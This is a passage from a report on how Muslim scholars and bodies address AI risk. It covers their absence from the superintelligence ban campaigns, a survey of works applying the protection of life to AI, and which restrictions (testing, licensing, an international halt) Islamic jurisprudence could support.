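In October 2025, more than 700 scientists, politicians and celebrities called for an end to the development of AI that could outsmart humans (SpaceDaily, *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest*, 2025). They signed the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which has since gathered 71,390 signatures. With so many signatories, some are very probably Muslim, but Muslim leaders are not prominent in the campaign. Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026) names the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim and the papal adviser Paolo Benanti, but no Muslim scholar or organisation.

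A broader coalition that published principles on AI in March 2026 had a similar profile. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, names two faith organisations among the signatories, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the G20 Interfaith Forum Association. The second is open to Muslims but does not specifically represent them.

Muslim leaders may disagree with these campaigns, or the organisers may have had better contacts among American churches. The second explanation seems at least as likely. The Institute for Security and Technology and the group AI and Faith are trying to widen those contacts by preparing material about AI's risks and ethical use for pastors, imams and religious teachers, with support from the Future of Life Institute.

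### What writers place under protection of life

Muslim academics who write about AI could have filled the gap that the official bodies left. They can seem to discuss mostly medicine and everyday harms, and six works give a rough test of that impression. This report has already mentioned five of them in connection with other questions. The sixth is a 2023 article by the legal scholar Ezieddin Elmahjub, in which he judges AI mainly by its benefit (maslaha).

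| Work | AI uses and dangers discussed |
|---|---|
| AbuTaleb and colleagues (2026) | Medical diagnosis and facial recognition, under protection of life; also the choice of human targets in war |
| *The Role of Islamic Ethical Principles* | Misuse in war and surveillance, under protection of life |
| *AI, Brain Death Detection, and Islamic Law* (2026) | Systems that help to judge whether a patient is dead |
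| Fazal (2026) | Existential threat, in an introductory remark |
| Olaniyi (2025) | AI compared with the project that built the atomic bomb |
| Elmahjub (2023) | Autonomy, privacy, fairness and transparency |

Medicine is prominent in these works, but the first two also deal with armies and police forces, and so with harms beyond the everyday, such as deaths in war. None of the works, even the two that mention danger on the largest scale, extends the protection of life to AI catastrophe.

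Six works that were not chosen at random are far too few to describe a literature, but they do suggest one reason for the gap. A writer looking for an example of each of the five purposes will naturally choose something familiar, and for the protection of life the obvious choice is a hospital. Readers can then easily assume that the purpose covers nothing beyond such examples.

### Restrictions and who supports them

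Testing before release has the broadest support. The *Canadian Muslim Journal* calls for independent safety audits. ICESCO's precautionary prudence also lends support to testing, though its paper does not call for tests of particular models. The Fiqh Academy's conditions almost require testing, because a developer can hardly know that a model poses no threat to security without checking for one.

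None of these bodies or authors explicitly calls for licensing. A government could still derive a licensing requirement from the Fiqh Academy's resolution, since a licence is a permission with conditions. A company that wanted to train a very powerful model would have to show in advance that it met those conditions. Opponents could quote ICESCO's assurance about commercial liberties, but the Mejelle's rule on incompetent physicians shows that jurists have long accepted limits on who may practise a dangerous trade.

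There is much less support for an international halt. The *Canadian Muslim Journal* backs the call by Hinton and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio for global limits on superintelligence. Chaudhary's collective right to refuse is compatible with a halt, but he does not demand one. The Muslim World League has asked only for common ethics.

The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. Jurists could defend such a rule with the maxim that a ruling lasts as long as its effective cause. If the reason for the ban is that nobody can control superintelligence, the ban should end when somebody can. The demand for public support resembles the ruler's duty to consult. The demand for consensus is a problem because a few stubborn experts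 could keep the ban in place long after the evidence had changed.

No Muslim body or author discussed here supports a permanent ban on AI, and the Fiqh Academy's default of permissibility rules one out. A permanent ban on AI systems built for mass killing would be consistent with the Academy's resolution, whose first condition is a lawful purpose. Khamenei's ruling on nuclear weapons, at least in its wider form, is the closest precedent for such a ban.
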